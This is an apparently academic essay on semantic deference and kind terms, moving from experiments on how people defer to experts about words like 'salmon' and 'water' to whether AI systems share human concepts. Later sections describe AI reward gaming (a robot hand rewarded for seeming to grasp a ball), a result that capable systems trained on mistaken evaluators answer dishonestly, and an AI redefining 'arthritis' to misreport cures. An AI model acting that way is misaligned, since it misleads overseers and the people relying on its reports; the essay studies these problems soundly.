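The form of an expert's statement can also affect how people respond. In *What we should do is…*, Harris and Lawson (2021) recruited 300 Americans online for each of two experiments. Everyone read 16 short descriptions of experts. For half the participants, the expert stated a fact, and for the other half, the expert recommended a course of action. In one item, a physician either reported that treatment with the drug MDMA reduces depression and anxiety by 40 percent or recommended decriminalizing it for that reason. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the proposal, how much it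 changed what they knew, and how much they trusted the expert.

In the first experiment, people gave higher ratings for support and changed knowledge when the expert stated a fact than when the expert gave advice, but they trusted the expert equally. In the second, the difference in support appeared only when the advice was about what "we" should do as a society, not what "you" should do. Harris and Lawson had expected people to resist personal advice more.

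They suggest that people become more vigilant when someone tells them what to do. A simpler explanation for the MDMA item is that a physician's knowledge of depression does not make her an authority on drug laws. Participants who believed her about the treatment but doubted her about the law drew the distinction that Mitchill's critics could have drawn about whale oil.

Harris and Lawson's result suggests a problem with the experiments that asked about categories or words, though their own did not. "According to most biologists, this is not a salmon" can be a report about the fish or an instruction about how to talk. A participant who takes it as an instruction may resist it even if she fully trusts the biologists' knowledge.

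### Two senses of "water"

Participants may also disagree with experts because they have a different sense of the word in mind. Malt found in 1994 that how much H₂O people think a liquid contains does not fully explain whether they call it water. They thought tea contained more H₂O than salt water (91 percent versus 83 percent), though they don't call tea water.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested Putnam's Twin Earth case and similar cases about gold and tigers. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Participants read about something that differed from the familiar kind in its underlying nature and either looked like that kind or did not. In the water case, they then chose between three statements: that it was water, that it was not water, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another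 sense, "not truly water at all".

When the thing looked like the familiar kind, the two-sense statement was the most popular answer for all three kinds. For gold, 68 percent chose it, 26 percent said the thing was not gold, and 6 percent said it was. The corresponding figures were 54, 25 and 21 percent for water, and 42, 37 and 21 percent for tigers. When the thing also looked different, most people said it was not a member of the kind.

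Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for membership in a kind, one based on appearance and one on deeper causes. A liquid can fully meet one criterion for water and completely fail the other. They distinguish such cases from borderline ones, in which a thing only partly meets a single criterion.

The setting affected which criterion people used. In one experiment, 456 participants heard about a university rule that students must receive water for a science practical, a town rule against creating pools of water without approval, or no rule. They were more inclined to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule than under the university's. The same pattern appeared with modified salmon, both in an online sample of 150 and among 193 people recruited through graduate programs at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so careless reading probably does not explain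 it.

A supporter of Putnam can interpret the main result differently. The two-sense statement ends with the claim that the liquid is ultimately not truly water, so people who chose it did not treat the two criteria as equals. If we add them to those who said plainly that the thing was not a member, 94 percent denied that the stuff was ultimately gold and 79 percent denied that the liquid was ultimately water. The salmon story also mentioned a laboratory report that put the fish in a different scientific category but described the difference as immaterial for other purposes, which gave participants a clear reason to answer differently in different settings.

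*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* challenges the two-sense reading. Its 600 online participants read about newly discovered samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, then answered one of three types of question set. The results did not confirm the predictions of the view that "water" has two extensions. The wording of the available answers probably greatly affects how many senses people appear to recognize.

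The effect of context that Tobia and colleagues found helps to explain Braisby's results, although their study was not designed to test deference. If a student thinks of salmon as something to eat, the biologists' judgment that something is not salmon may seem to her true in a biology class but irrelevant at dinner. She can reject it without doubting their knowledge or misunderstanding the word "salmon".

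### A survey of what people defer to

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2019), in *Proposition d'une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs*, designed an online survey to find out whether people defer to usage, to experts or to the thing itself. French speakers sort pictures of a sparrow, a robin, a hen, an ostrich, a penguin and a bat into four groups, from "completely a bird" to "not at all a bird". They then receive a piece of information and may sort the pictures again.

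There are four kinds of information:

- how people use the word;
- a list of features from which participants pick their own definition;
- a definition from a current authority, such as a dictionary;
- a story in which future research shows that some things do not belong to the kind.

Each participant receives only one of these for most words, but all four, in varying order, for two words. If she moves a picture, she then says whether she now better understands the sense she had in mind from the start or thinks the question is about another sense of the word. This follow-up addresses the problem Tobia and colleagues raise, because a person who has switched senses has not corrected herself. De Brabanter and Leclercq compare it with a 2009 study by Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja, who asked people who had changed their minds whether their first answers had been correct and whether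 they had been justified.

The survey also covers words that philosophers do not usually treat as kind terms. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* lists "summer", "contract" and "rape" among them. If people revise what they count as a contract after reading about future discoveries, De Brabanter and Leclercq will conclude that people treat contracts, like gold, as having a nature to discover.

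The prompts do not cleanly separate the three targets. For "furniture", participants were told, as information about usage, that 90 percent of American students listed a chair when asked for examples and only 3 percent listed a rug. These figures show which examples come to mind, and someone who forgets to list rugs may still call a rug furniture. The expert on furniture is a dictionary, which mostly reports usage. The future discoveries come from future experts, so a participant who revises her answer may be trusting those experts about facts.

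De Brabanter and Leclercq have not published data that would show how serious these problems are. The 2019 paper is a proposal, and the abstract about contracts describes a survey still at the pre-test stage. In a conference talk, Leclercq and De Brabanter (2023) said their empirical investigations show that deference to the thing itself extends beyond natural kinds, but the abstract cites only the 2019 proposal in support.

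### An experiment that would tell them apart

A better experiment would combine parts of these designs. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends testing theories of reference against how people actually use words, preferably by getting them to produce the words themselves, instead of asking for their intuitions about reference. For a modified salmon, the procedure could go as follows:

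1. Participants say whether the fish is a salmon before they hear anyone else's opinion.
2. They learn the relevant facts about its genes, its ancestry and whether it can breed with wild salmon, and they answer again.
3. They learn that biologists who agree on all these facts have decided to call it a salmon, or not to. Other participants get the same decision from shoppers, or from a group with no special knowledge of fish or of how people talk about them. Each participant hears only one decision.
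4. Anyone who changes her answer says whether her previous answer was false, or whether she is now using the word differently.
5. Some days later, and in private, she describes the fish in her own words to someone who has not heard the decision.

A person who changes her answer at the second step is responding to facts about the fish. If she changes it only at the third step, she may be letting the biologists settle what "salmon" covers, since they have told her nothing new about the fish. If shoppers have the same effect as biologists and the uninformed group has none, she is more likely to be deferring to general usage. If the uninformed group has the same effect too, compliance is the best explanation, especially if she goes back to her old word in private.

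The fourth step would help distinguish deference from a mere change of vocabulary. Burge's patient thought he had been wrong about his thigh, whereas someone who starts calling Pluto a dwarf planet may think she was right to call it a planet in 2005.

Braisby's students saw the same apple twice with opposite verdicts, so they could easily have guessed what he was studying. Some may have changed their answers because they thought he expected it. To avoid this, each participant should hear only one verdict.

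The third step is the hardest to make convincing, because participants may suspect that the biologists know something they have not mentioned. The astronomers' vote on Pluto nearly met this condition, since the members openly chose a definition and discovered nothing about Pluto that day. A researcher who questioned the same people shortly before and after the vote could have seen who changed their use of "planet" without any new facts to explain the change.

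## How an AI system could inherit human kind concepts

The people in the deference experiments had eaten fish and washed with soap long before anyone asked them about odd cases. A language model has no such experience. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. When a model writes "this ring is probably gold", its word "gold" may have the same extension as it has among people. The model would then have an inherited concept of gold, acquired from human language, and would resemble the ring's buyer, who uses the word without being able to test the metal. But some philosophers think the model's word has no extension.

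### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe ants that happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which consisted of the same false claim. He has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone.

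The argument then runs as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him, could not tell him from Gödel, and has no true beliefs of any substance about him.
2. So reference does not require such experience, abilities or beliefs. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A language model that learned the name from the same article also lacks experience of Peano, but this does not stop its word from referring to him.
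4. So if the model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen respond to the objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone cannot determine what they stand for. They answer that the model receives "forms with particular histories of referential use", though they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. "Elm", for example, refers to elms partly because of the word's history and partly, they think, because ordinary speakers defer to experts on trees. A model's inability to tell elms from beeches would be no more of an obstacle to referring to elms than the same inability was for Putnam.

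They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and can only read and write messages on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. His case is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires seeing and touching things. But Izzy is a human with wishes and intentions, so his case does not show that a system without them could refer.

Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots but not about plain language models. On his account, what a system can represent depends on its function. A medical chatbot has to find out what is wrong with its user, so it needs to represent skin, rashes and swelling. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, only had the function of continuing a text, and Butlin thinks it represented words but not the things they name. He thinks it answered many trivia questions correctly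 because likely sequences of words tend to match the facts. A chatbot has never had a headache, and Butlin treats the resulting gap in its understanding as the kind of incomplete understanding Burge described. He regards training that adjusts a system's usage to human usage as a form of deference. If he is right, a chatbot can share the concept of arthritis much as Burge's patient does.

Butlin's distinction has become harder to apply, because companies now train language models further to answer questions correctly and write working programs. By his criterion, the purposes that shaped a system determine its function, so these models may represent more than text. His account of deference faces a different difficulty, because Burge's patient changes his own mind when the doctor corrects him. Engineers instead change the numbers inside a model, and adjusting something to match a standard does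 not make it defer to that standard.

### Whether reference requires an intention

Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to keep its reference. This condition would prevent a model without intentions from borrowing the reference of anyone's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from a similar requirement in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models cannot have these.

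Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first claim with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They will assume she is talking about the equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would call her statement false because she meant the animal. If a model produced the sentence without any intention, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was about. The intention can consist in the way a speaker's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", so it doesn't have to be a conscious thought.

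Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second claim by describing how models process text. A model first splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. The list for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same sort of program can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words. They conclude that if a model has any beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to occur together.

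The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the process. In the networks behind current models, each later layer changes the numbers for a token based on the tokens around it, so the numbers for "bat" differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. This does not prove that a model intends anything. But if an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and what a speaker says, researchers would have to look inside a trained model to find out whether it has one, because a description of how engineers trained it would not be enough.

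Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow that Sita might overhear someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeat it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. Her word then means whatever the first speaker meant by it. They think such cases are rare for ambiguous words, but similar cases are common for kind terms, since many people talk about elms without knowing what distinguishes them from other trees. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that Sita still intends to pass on what she heard, which brings the argument back to Kripke's requirement.

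Another of their thought experiments threatens reference less than it may seem to. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but quite different meanings. A model trained on this community's texts would contain the same numbers and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. They use this case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that a model's text gets its meaning from human text, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. But Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth were also internally identical, and Putnam did not conclude that their words referred to nothing.

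Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn a lot from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers supply the meaning. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer that mentions "bats", assumes the word refers to the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. On this view, a chatbot's text can be a useful guide to metals and diseases even though the chatbot has not made any claims about them.

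Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, that a word's history does not determine its reference, even for people. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because XYZ had no part in how people here came to use the word, but it cannot explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, which was present wherever water was.

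Ostertag argues that deferring to chemists does not remove the difficulty. Whenever chemists call a sample water, they too are in the presence of oxygen. Nor do they use the word only for pure samples of H₂O, since they ask for a glass of water like everyone else, and even in the laboratory the sort of sample they mean depends on the experiment. A layperson would have to defer to just the right uses of the word, and the word's history does not explain how she could.

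This is a strong objection to relying on history alone, but something other than an intention could supply what is missing. When Putnam's teacher points to a glass and says "this *liquid* is water", the word "liquid" excludes the oxygen in the glass. A model can learn from text that water is a liquid and that oxygen is a gas at room temperature. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some kind of inference, and they point out that language models are good at learning connections between words.

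Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have intentions to refer, or if deference is not essential to reference. He doubts that either condition holds. The second holds if Cappelen and Deutsch's pure externalism is right. Mandelkern and Linzen think a child has an undemanding intention, to use words as the people around her do, and they leave open whether models have it too. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether reference requires an intention and, if it does, how little can count as one. The earlier case of the beginner who repeats a sentence about tigers suggests that a causal history is not enough. But the beginner could do nothing else with the word. A current model is much closer to a competent speaker, whether or not it intends anything, because it can explain what tigers are, answer questions about them and retract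 a mistake.

### Human words with other contents

A system could also use a human word and mean something else by it. In an earlier book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a system's term can denote the dominant source of the information the system received with that term in training. On this proposal, "gold" would denote gold for a model as long as most of that information came from gold. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name such as "Muhammad" has millions of bearers, so either no single source is dominant, or a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer Muhammad Ali. The objection is weaker for "gold", since most uses of the word trace back to a single metal.

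Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, later explored the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike any of ours. If a credit-rating system outputs "Lucie is high risk", the output need not mean that Lucie is high risk. The system, they write, "could be using our words to express its contents". They also describe a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It singles out a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, and no human word applies to it.

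Cappelen and Dever aim to show that such contents are possible, and they call much of their discussion exploratory. The possibility is easier to assess when people give a system labels for one familiar kind and the system learns its own way to match them.

### A thousand labeled pieces of metal

In an invented example, experts label 1,000 pieces of metal as gold. They test only the surface, so they cannot detect that 10 of the pieces are fakes with a tungsten core under a thick layer of gold. An AI system that learns from these labels receives the surface test results and the speed of sound through each piece, a measurement the experts do not know how to interpret. Sound travels faster through tungsten than through gold, so the system has the information it needs to tell the fakes apart. The experts have also correctly labeled many other pieces as not gold, so calling everything gold would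 not work.

A rule that predicts what the experts will say matches all 1,000 of the labels for gold. A rule that tracks the metal matches 990, because the experts mislabeled the other 10 pieces. Training adjusts a system to reduce differences between its answers and the labels, so it treats the second rule's correct answers on those 10 pieces as mistakes. A common method penalizes a system by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. If both rules assign a probability of 99.9 percent to each of their answers, the average penalty is about 0.001 for the rule that predicts the experts and about 0.07 for the rule that tracks the metal, or about 70 times as much.

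The rule that predicts the experts' judgments is also the simpler one here, because it needs only the surface test. So we can't rely on a preference for simpler rules to make the system ignore the 10 odd cases.

If Putnam was right about standard samples, "gold" in this system's answers could still refer only to gold, even though the system's rule also picks out the fakes, because 990 of the 1,000 samples are gold. The system would then be wrong about the fakes, just as Archimedes was wrong about the metal X.

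Better labels would change the scores. Suppose that the experts start melting a small sample from the core of each piece, and that this exposes all the fakes. The scores for the same 1,000 pieces are then:

| Rule | Matches with the original labels | Matches with the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts experts who test the surface | 1,000 | 990 |
| Tracks the metal | 990 | 1,000 |
| Predicts experts who melt a sample | 990 | 1,000 |

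The experts might be able to melt samples from only 100 pieces. If they choose the pieces at random, they have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one fake. They would do better to start with the pieces whose sound measurements are unusual, even if they do not yet know what the measurements mean.

Corrected labels are evidence that the system is not just predicting the result of the surface test, but they do not show whether it is tracking the metal or predicting the judgments of better-equipped experts. These two rules will differ if the system later examines museum pieces that nobody may cut or melt, because the experts will be able to use only the surface test.

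It could also help to consider what the experts believed when they gave their labels. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. Lang and Forré propose to treat such a reward as a reward for what the person believed had happened. By the same reasoning, if an expert mistakes gilded tungsten for solid gold and calls it gold, her label shows that she counts solid gold as gold, not that she counts gilded tungsten as gold.

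Their mathematics also indicates which labels would be informative. They treat a person's evaluation as a sum over features, in which each feature counts according to how much the person values it and how strongly she believes it to be present. For the metal, the sum could be

evaluation = *a* × (gold surface) + *b* × (gold core)

where each feature is 1 if the expert believes it is present and 0 if she believes it is absent. If she always believes that a piece has both features or neither, her labels reveal only *a* + *b*. They do not show whether she cares about the surface or the core. But if someone cuts a fake in half in front of her and she says that it isn't gold, her answer shows that a gold surface is not enough. This is evidence of the kind that Putnam imagined getting from Archimedes, and it favors the rule that tracks the metal. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list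 of the features people think in terms of, and much of their paper is about making do with a less exact model.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

A system that has learned to predict the experts may still have worked out that the 10 pieces are tungsten inside. It would then call them gold because that answer earned the reward. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this general difficulty in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a system to report what it knows, even where a human evaluator would believe something else. The knowledge is latent in that it concerns facts hidden from the people who ask. They may lack some of the system's information, or they may have it but be unable to interpret it, like the experts with the sound measurements.

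Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem in terms of causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects and from information to the decisions that use it. Their first example is a system that reads weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining. Applied to the metal, the diagram has these parts:

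- **Y**, whether the piece is gold, which affects the surface test and the sound measurement;
- **D**, the system's answer, which depends on both measurements;
- **E**, the experts' verdict, which depends only on the surface test;
- **U**, the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 if it does not.

No arrow runs directly from Y to U, because the experts cannot base the reward on a fact they do not observe.

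An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. That is, the answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y′*,

Pr(Y = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = *y′* | observations)

where the probabilities are the system's own. A soccer referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers would then encourage honesty, but only if the evaluators knew which answers were true.

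In their first negative result, Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because its answers match what the evaluators would believe. A system is robustly capable if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward however the circumstances change. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluators' most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose that for a piece with a gold surface and an unusual sound measurement, the probability that it is gold is 1 percent and the probability that the experts will call it gold is 99 percent. The honest answer, "not gold", then has an expected reward of 0.01, and "gold" has an expected reward of 0.99, so a robustly capable system answers "gold".

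Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the experts usually caught such fakes but missed 10 because they were tired, the best prediction of their verdict on a fake would still be "not gold", which is also the honest answer.

The second result applies even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, as with the corrected labels. Honest answers and predicted verdicts then earn the same reward. If the evaluators would be wrong in other circumstances, as with the museum pieces, training may produce a system that predicts their verdicts instead of answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method that depends only on how a system behaves can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

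The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The system is not mistaken about what it observes.
- For the first result, the system makes a single decision that affects nothing except its reward, and the best decision depends on how probable the various facts are. The result holds for almost all such situations.
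- For the second result, the training method is indifferent between all systems that do equally well in training, at least as far as the developers know.

The first result follows directly from rewarding a system for agreeing with people who make predictable mistakes. It covers only systems that earn the highest reward, and a real system might never learn to predict such a rare mistake. The second result concerns what training may produce and does not show that a dishonest system is likely. It assumes indifference, so it would not apply if developers had good reason to think that training favors honest systems over equally successful dishonest ones. Developers might also look inside the system for signs of what it takes to be true, which would give them evidence beyond its behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on such signs for future work but do not offer a solution.

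### Questions about variables the system lacks

For kind concepts, the most important assumption is that people and the system share the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system may divide up the world quite differently from people. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable Y that matches nothing in the system's world model, its representation of what exists and how those things behave. Their definition doesn't cover this case, because it requires the system to report the most probable value of Y, and a system without Y assigns no probabilities to it.

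An AI system that has no variable for a human kind can sometimes still answer questions about it. For example, a system might represent nephrite and jadeite but not jade. It could honestly tell a jeweler that a stone is jade if the stone is probably one of the two. But suppose a system sorts metals by a property that only some gold has, and that some other metals have too. If no combination of its variables picks out exactly the gold, someone has to decide which of its categories is close enough to gold before anyone can judge whether its answer is honest.

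Cappelen and Dever discuss two ways of dealing with contents that an AI system has and people lack. People can settle for a similar or overlapping content of their own, accepting that the match is imperfect, or they can adopt the system's category. They could introduce a word such as "gloobish" for whatever makes a red light on the system flash. If the word only means "what makes the light flash", they have learned nothing about the category. They would do better to use "gloobish" for the property itself and let the system's use determine which property that is. Cappelen and Dever are unsure that this is possible, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that she knows more about the subject, and they doubt that an AI system has knowledge in the sense that people do.

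## Whose judgment counts once an AI knows more than the experts

In Cappelen and Dever's examples, an AI system finds a new category and people have to decide whether to adopt it. A system can also learn a category from people and then discover facts about the category's members that nobody else knows. If the system has a goal that mentions the category, such as making diamonds or curing arthritis, it then has to work out what the goal requires in light of the discovery. AI researchers call this the ontology identification problem, because "ontology" is their usual name for a world model.

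### Diamonds after nuclear physics

The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. In it, a machine's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, since it consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they give the machine a world model in which atoms have no parts. A carbon atom in this model is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The machine tries to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

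The machine then does experiments that reveal protons and neutrons, and its best model of the world no longer contains any objects of type 6. A chemist in this position would say that carbon atoms had turned out to have nuclei with six protons, and she would want diamonds as much as before. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding", because the goal, or utility function, must be linked to new objects. The article describes finding a formula for this as an open problem.

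The machine will behave more strangely if its programmers let it consider only worlds made of basic atoms. The simplest such world that fits the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's sensors. The machine would believe that real carbon could exist only outside that computer, so it would try to make diamonds there. It is hard to guess what the machine would actually do.

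New physics could cause the problem, but according to Arbital, a system would probably run into it much earlier, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Putnam's account of kind terms supports the chemist's response, since it implies that carbon had six protons all along. Carbon-14 is a harder case. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but its two extra neutrons make it radioactive, so half the atoms in a diamond made of it would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. A chemist who studies bonds will count it as carbon, but someone who wants a diamond to last forever may not want the machine to make diamonds from it.

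Arbital compares the case of carbon-14 with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree about the size of a chimpanzee's frontal cortex and its inability to use complex language. But anyone who redefines "person" in terms of such traits is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

The general problem is older than the diamond example. Peter de Blanc described an early version in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an agent uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its programmers replace that model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal no longer determines which states the agent should prefer.

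De Blanc proposed translating the goal automatically. Suppose U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ(t | s) is the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state t in the old one. The value of s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

where the sum covers all the old states. To find φ, he looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. A good pair lets the agent translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same result as if it had never left. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

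He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that there are five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle location about equally between the old second and third locations. The right end therefore kept a value of 1 and every other location got 0, which is what most people would expect.

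The example works well partly because the goal concerns an end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location, the same map would give the new second location a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. Whether the middle location is half as good depends on why someone wanted the agent to stand there, and neither model includes that information. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and requires too much computation for large ones.

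### Mathematics that experts cannot yet follow

In mathematics, AI systems now produce results faster than people can absorb them, though they have not overtaken experts in every field. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased model that needed, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

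Independent checks have since supported some of the most important claims. One manuscript proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and human experts had worked through the proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, developed with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

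The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands this proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians were also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, which mentions the draft, also warns that this kind of AI ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

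A computer can check that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it proves what people wanted to know. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) adds that Hansen thought the code probably did contain a solution. Mathematicians can check whether a proof answers the intended question because they have precise statements of their problems, whereas doctors have no comparably precise statement of what counts as arthritis.

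### One hundred and fifteen patients

In the following invented example, a hospital has trained an AI system on rheumatologists' diagnoses and told it to cure arthritis. The system discovers two disease processes that no doctor knew about, which it calls mechanism A and mechanism B. A drug that stops A has no effect on B. The hospital has 115 patients with painful inflammation:

| Patients | Number | Do rheumatologists call it arthritis? | Is it arthritis by the AI's theory? |
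|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A in the joints | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism B in the joints | 20 | Yes | No |
| Mechanism A in a muscle | 15 | No | Yes |

The rheumatologists count 100 cases of arthritis and the system counts 95. They agree on 80 patients and disagree about 35 others. The doctors can accept all the system's findings about the two mechanisms and still disagree with it about which patients have arthritis.

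The answer partly depends on whether arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. Burge's doctor thought so, and current medical usage partly supports him. Doctors apply the word both to gout, in which crystals irritate a joint, and to osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage breaks down. They know that the causes differ but still count both as arthritis. By that standard, the 20 patients with mechanism B have arthritis and the 15 with a muscle disease do not.

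Not all medical terms work this way. After Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882, doctors could recognize the same disease in the lungs, the spine and the lymph nodes, although it looks very different in each. If the hospital had told the system to cure tuberculosis, the system would have been right to include disease caused by the same bacterium in a new part of the body. "Arthritis" could in principle come to be defined by a cause too, since the man in Burge's sofa case shows that someone can sensibly doubt even an accepted definition. At present, though, the word seems to refer to inflammation in the joints more than to a particular cause.

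### The experts as they judged at training

The simplest policy is to hold the system to the standard rheumatologists used when they made the diagnoses it learned from. Its task is then to try to cure 100 patients, including the 20 with mechanism B but not the 15 with a muscle disease.

This gives the hospital a fixed standard for checking the system's work. If the system could revise the meaning of "arthritis", it might report that it had cured every case while 20 people still had swollen joints. The doctors' standard was also the only one anyone at the hospital had in mind when they gave the instruction.

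Putnam rejected this view, known as operationalism, in the case of gold. Extending it to interpret an AI system's instructions raises the same objection, because no discovery could ever show that the standard was faulty. A hospital that had fixed its standard for tuberculosis in 1881 would probably have gone on missing infections outside the lungs.

A defender of deference can weaken the objection by distinguishing the doctors' standard from their individual diagnoses. If a rheumatologist mistook a sprained knee for arthritis, she misapplied her own standard, and the system should not copy her mistake, just as it should not call gilded tungsten gold. This distinction handles wrong diagnoses, but it doesn't help when the standard itself needs to change.

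### The experts after they learn the findings

The system could instead teach the rheumatologists what it has discovered and then follow their revised judgment. De Brabanter and Leclercq's idea of "ultimate experts" is similar, although their experts do not learn from an AI system.

This policy uses the new knowledge while leaving the decision to people. It also fits how Burge's patient responded to correction. Rheumatologists who learn about the two mechanisms might likewise conclude they had been wrong about some of their patients.

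However, learning about the mechanisms does not tell them what to conclude. They could reasonably adopt any of these rules:

- Arthritis is inflammation of the joints, whatever the mechanism. There are 100 cases.
- Arthritis is mechanism A, wherever it occurs. There are 95 cases.
- Arthritis is mechanism A in the joints. There are 80 cases.
- Arthritis is either mechanism in any of these places. There are 115 cases.

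All four rules are compatible with everything the system has found. The rheumatologists would have to choose one, much as astronomers chose a definition of "planet", and they might not agree. The policy therefore doesn't settle the example until they choose.

Teaching them also poses a practical difficulty. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. If a theory of disease were equally hard to follow, doctors would have to rely on the system's summary. They would have heard about the mechanisms without understanding them, and their judgment might depend on which details the system included.

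### The AI's theory, applied to human samples

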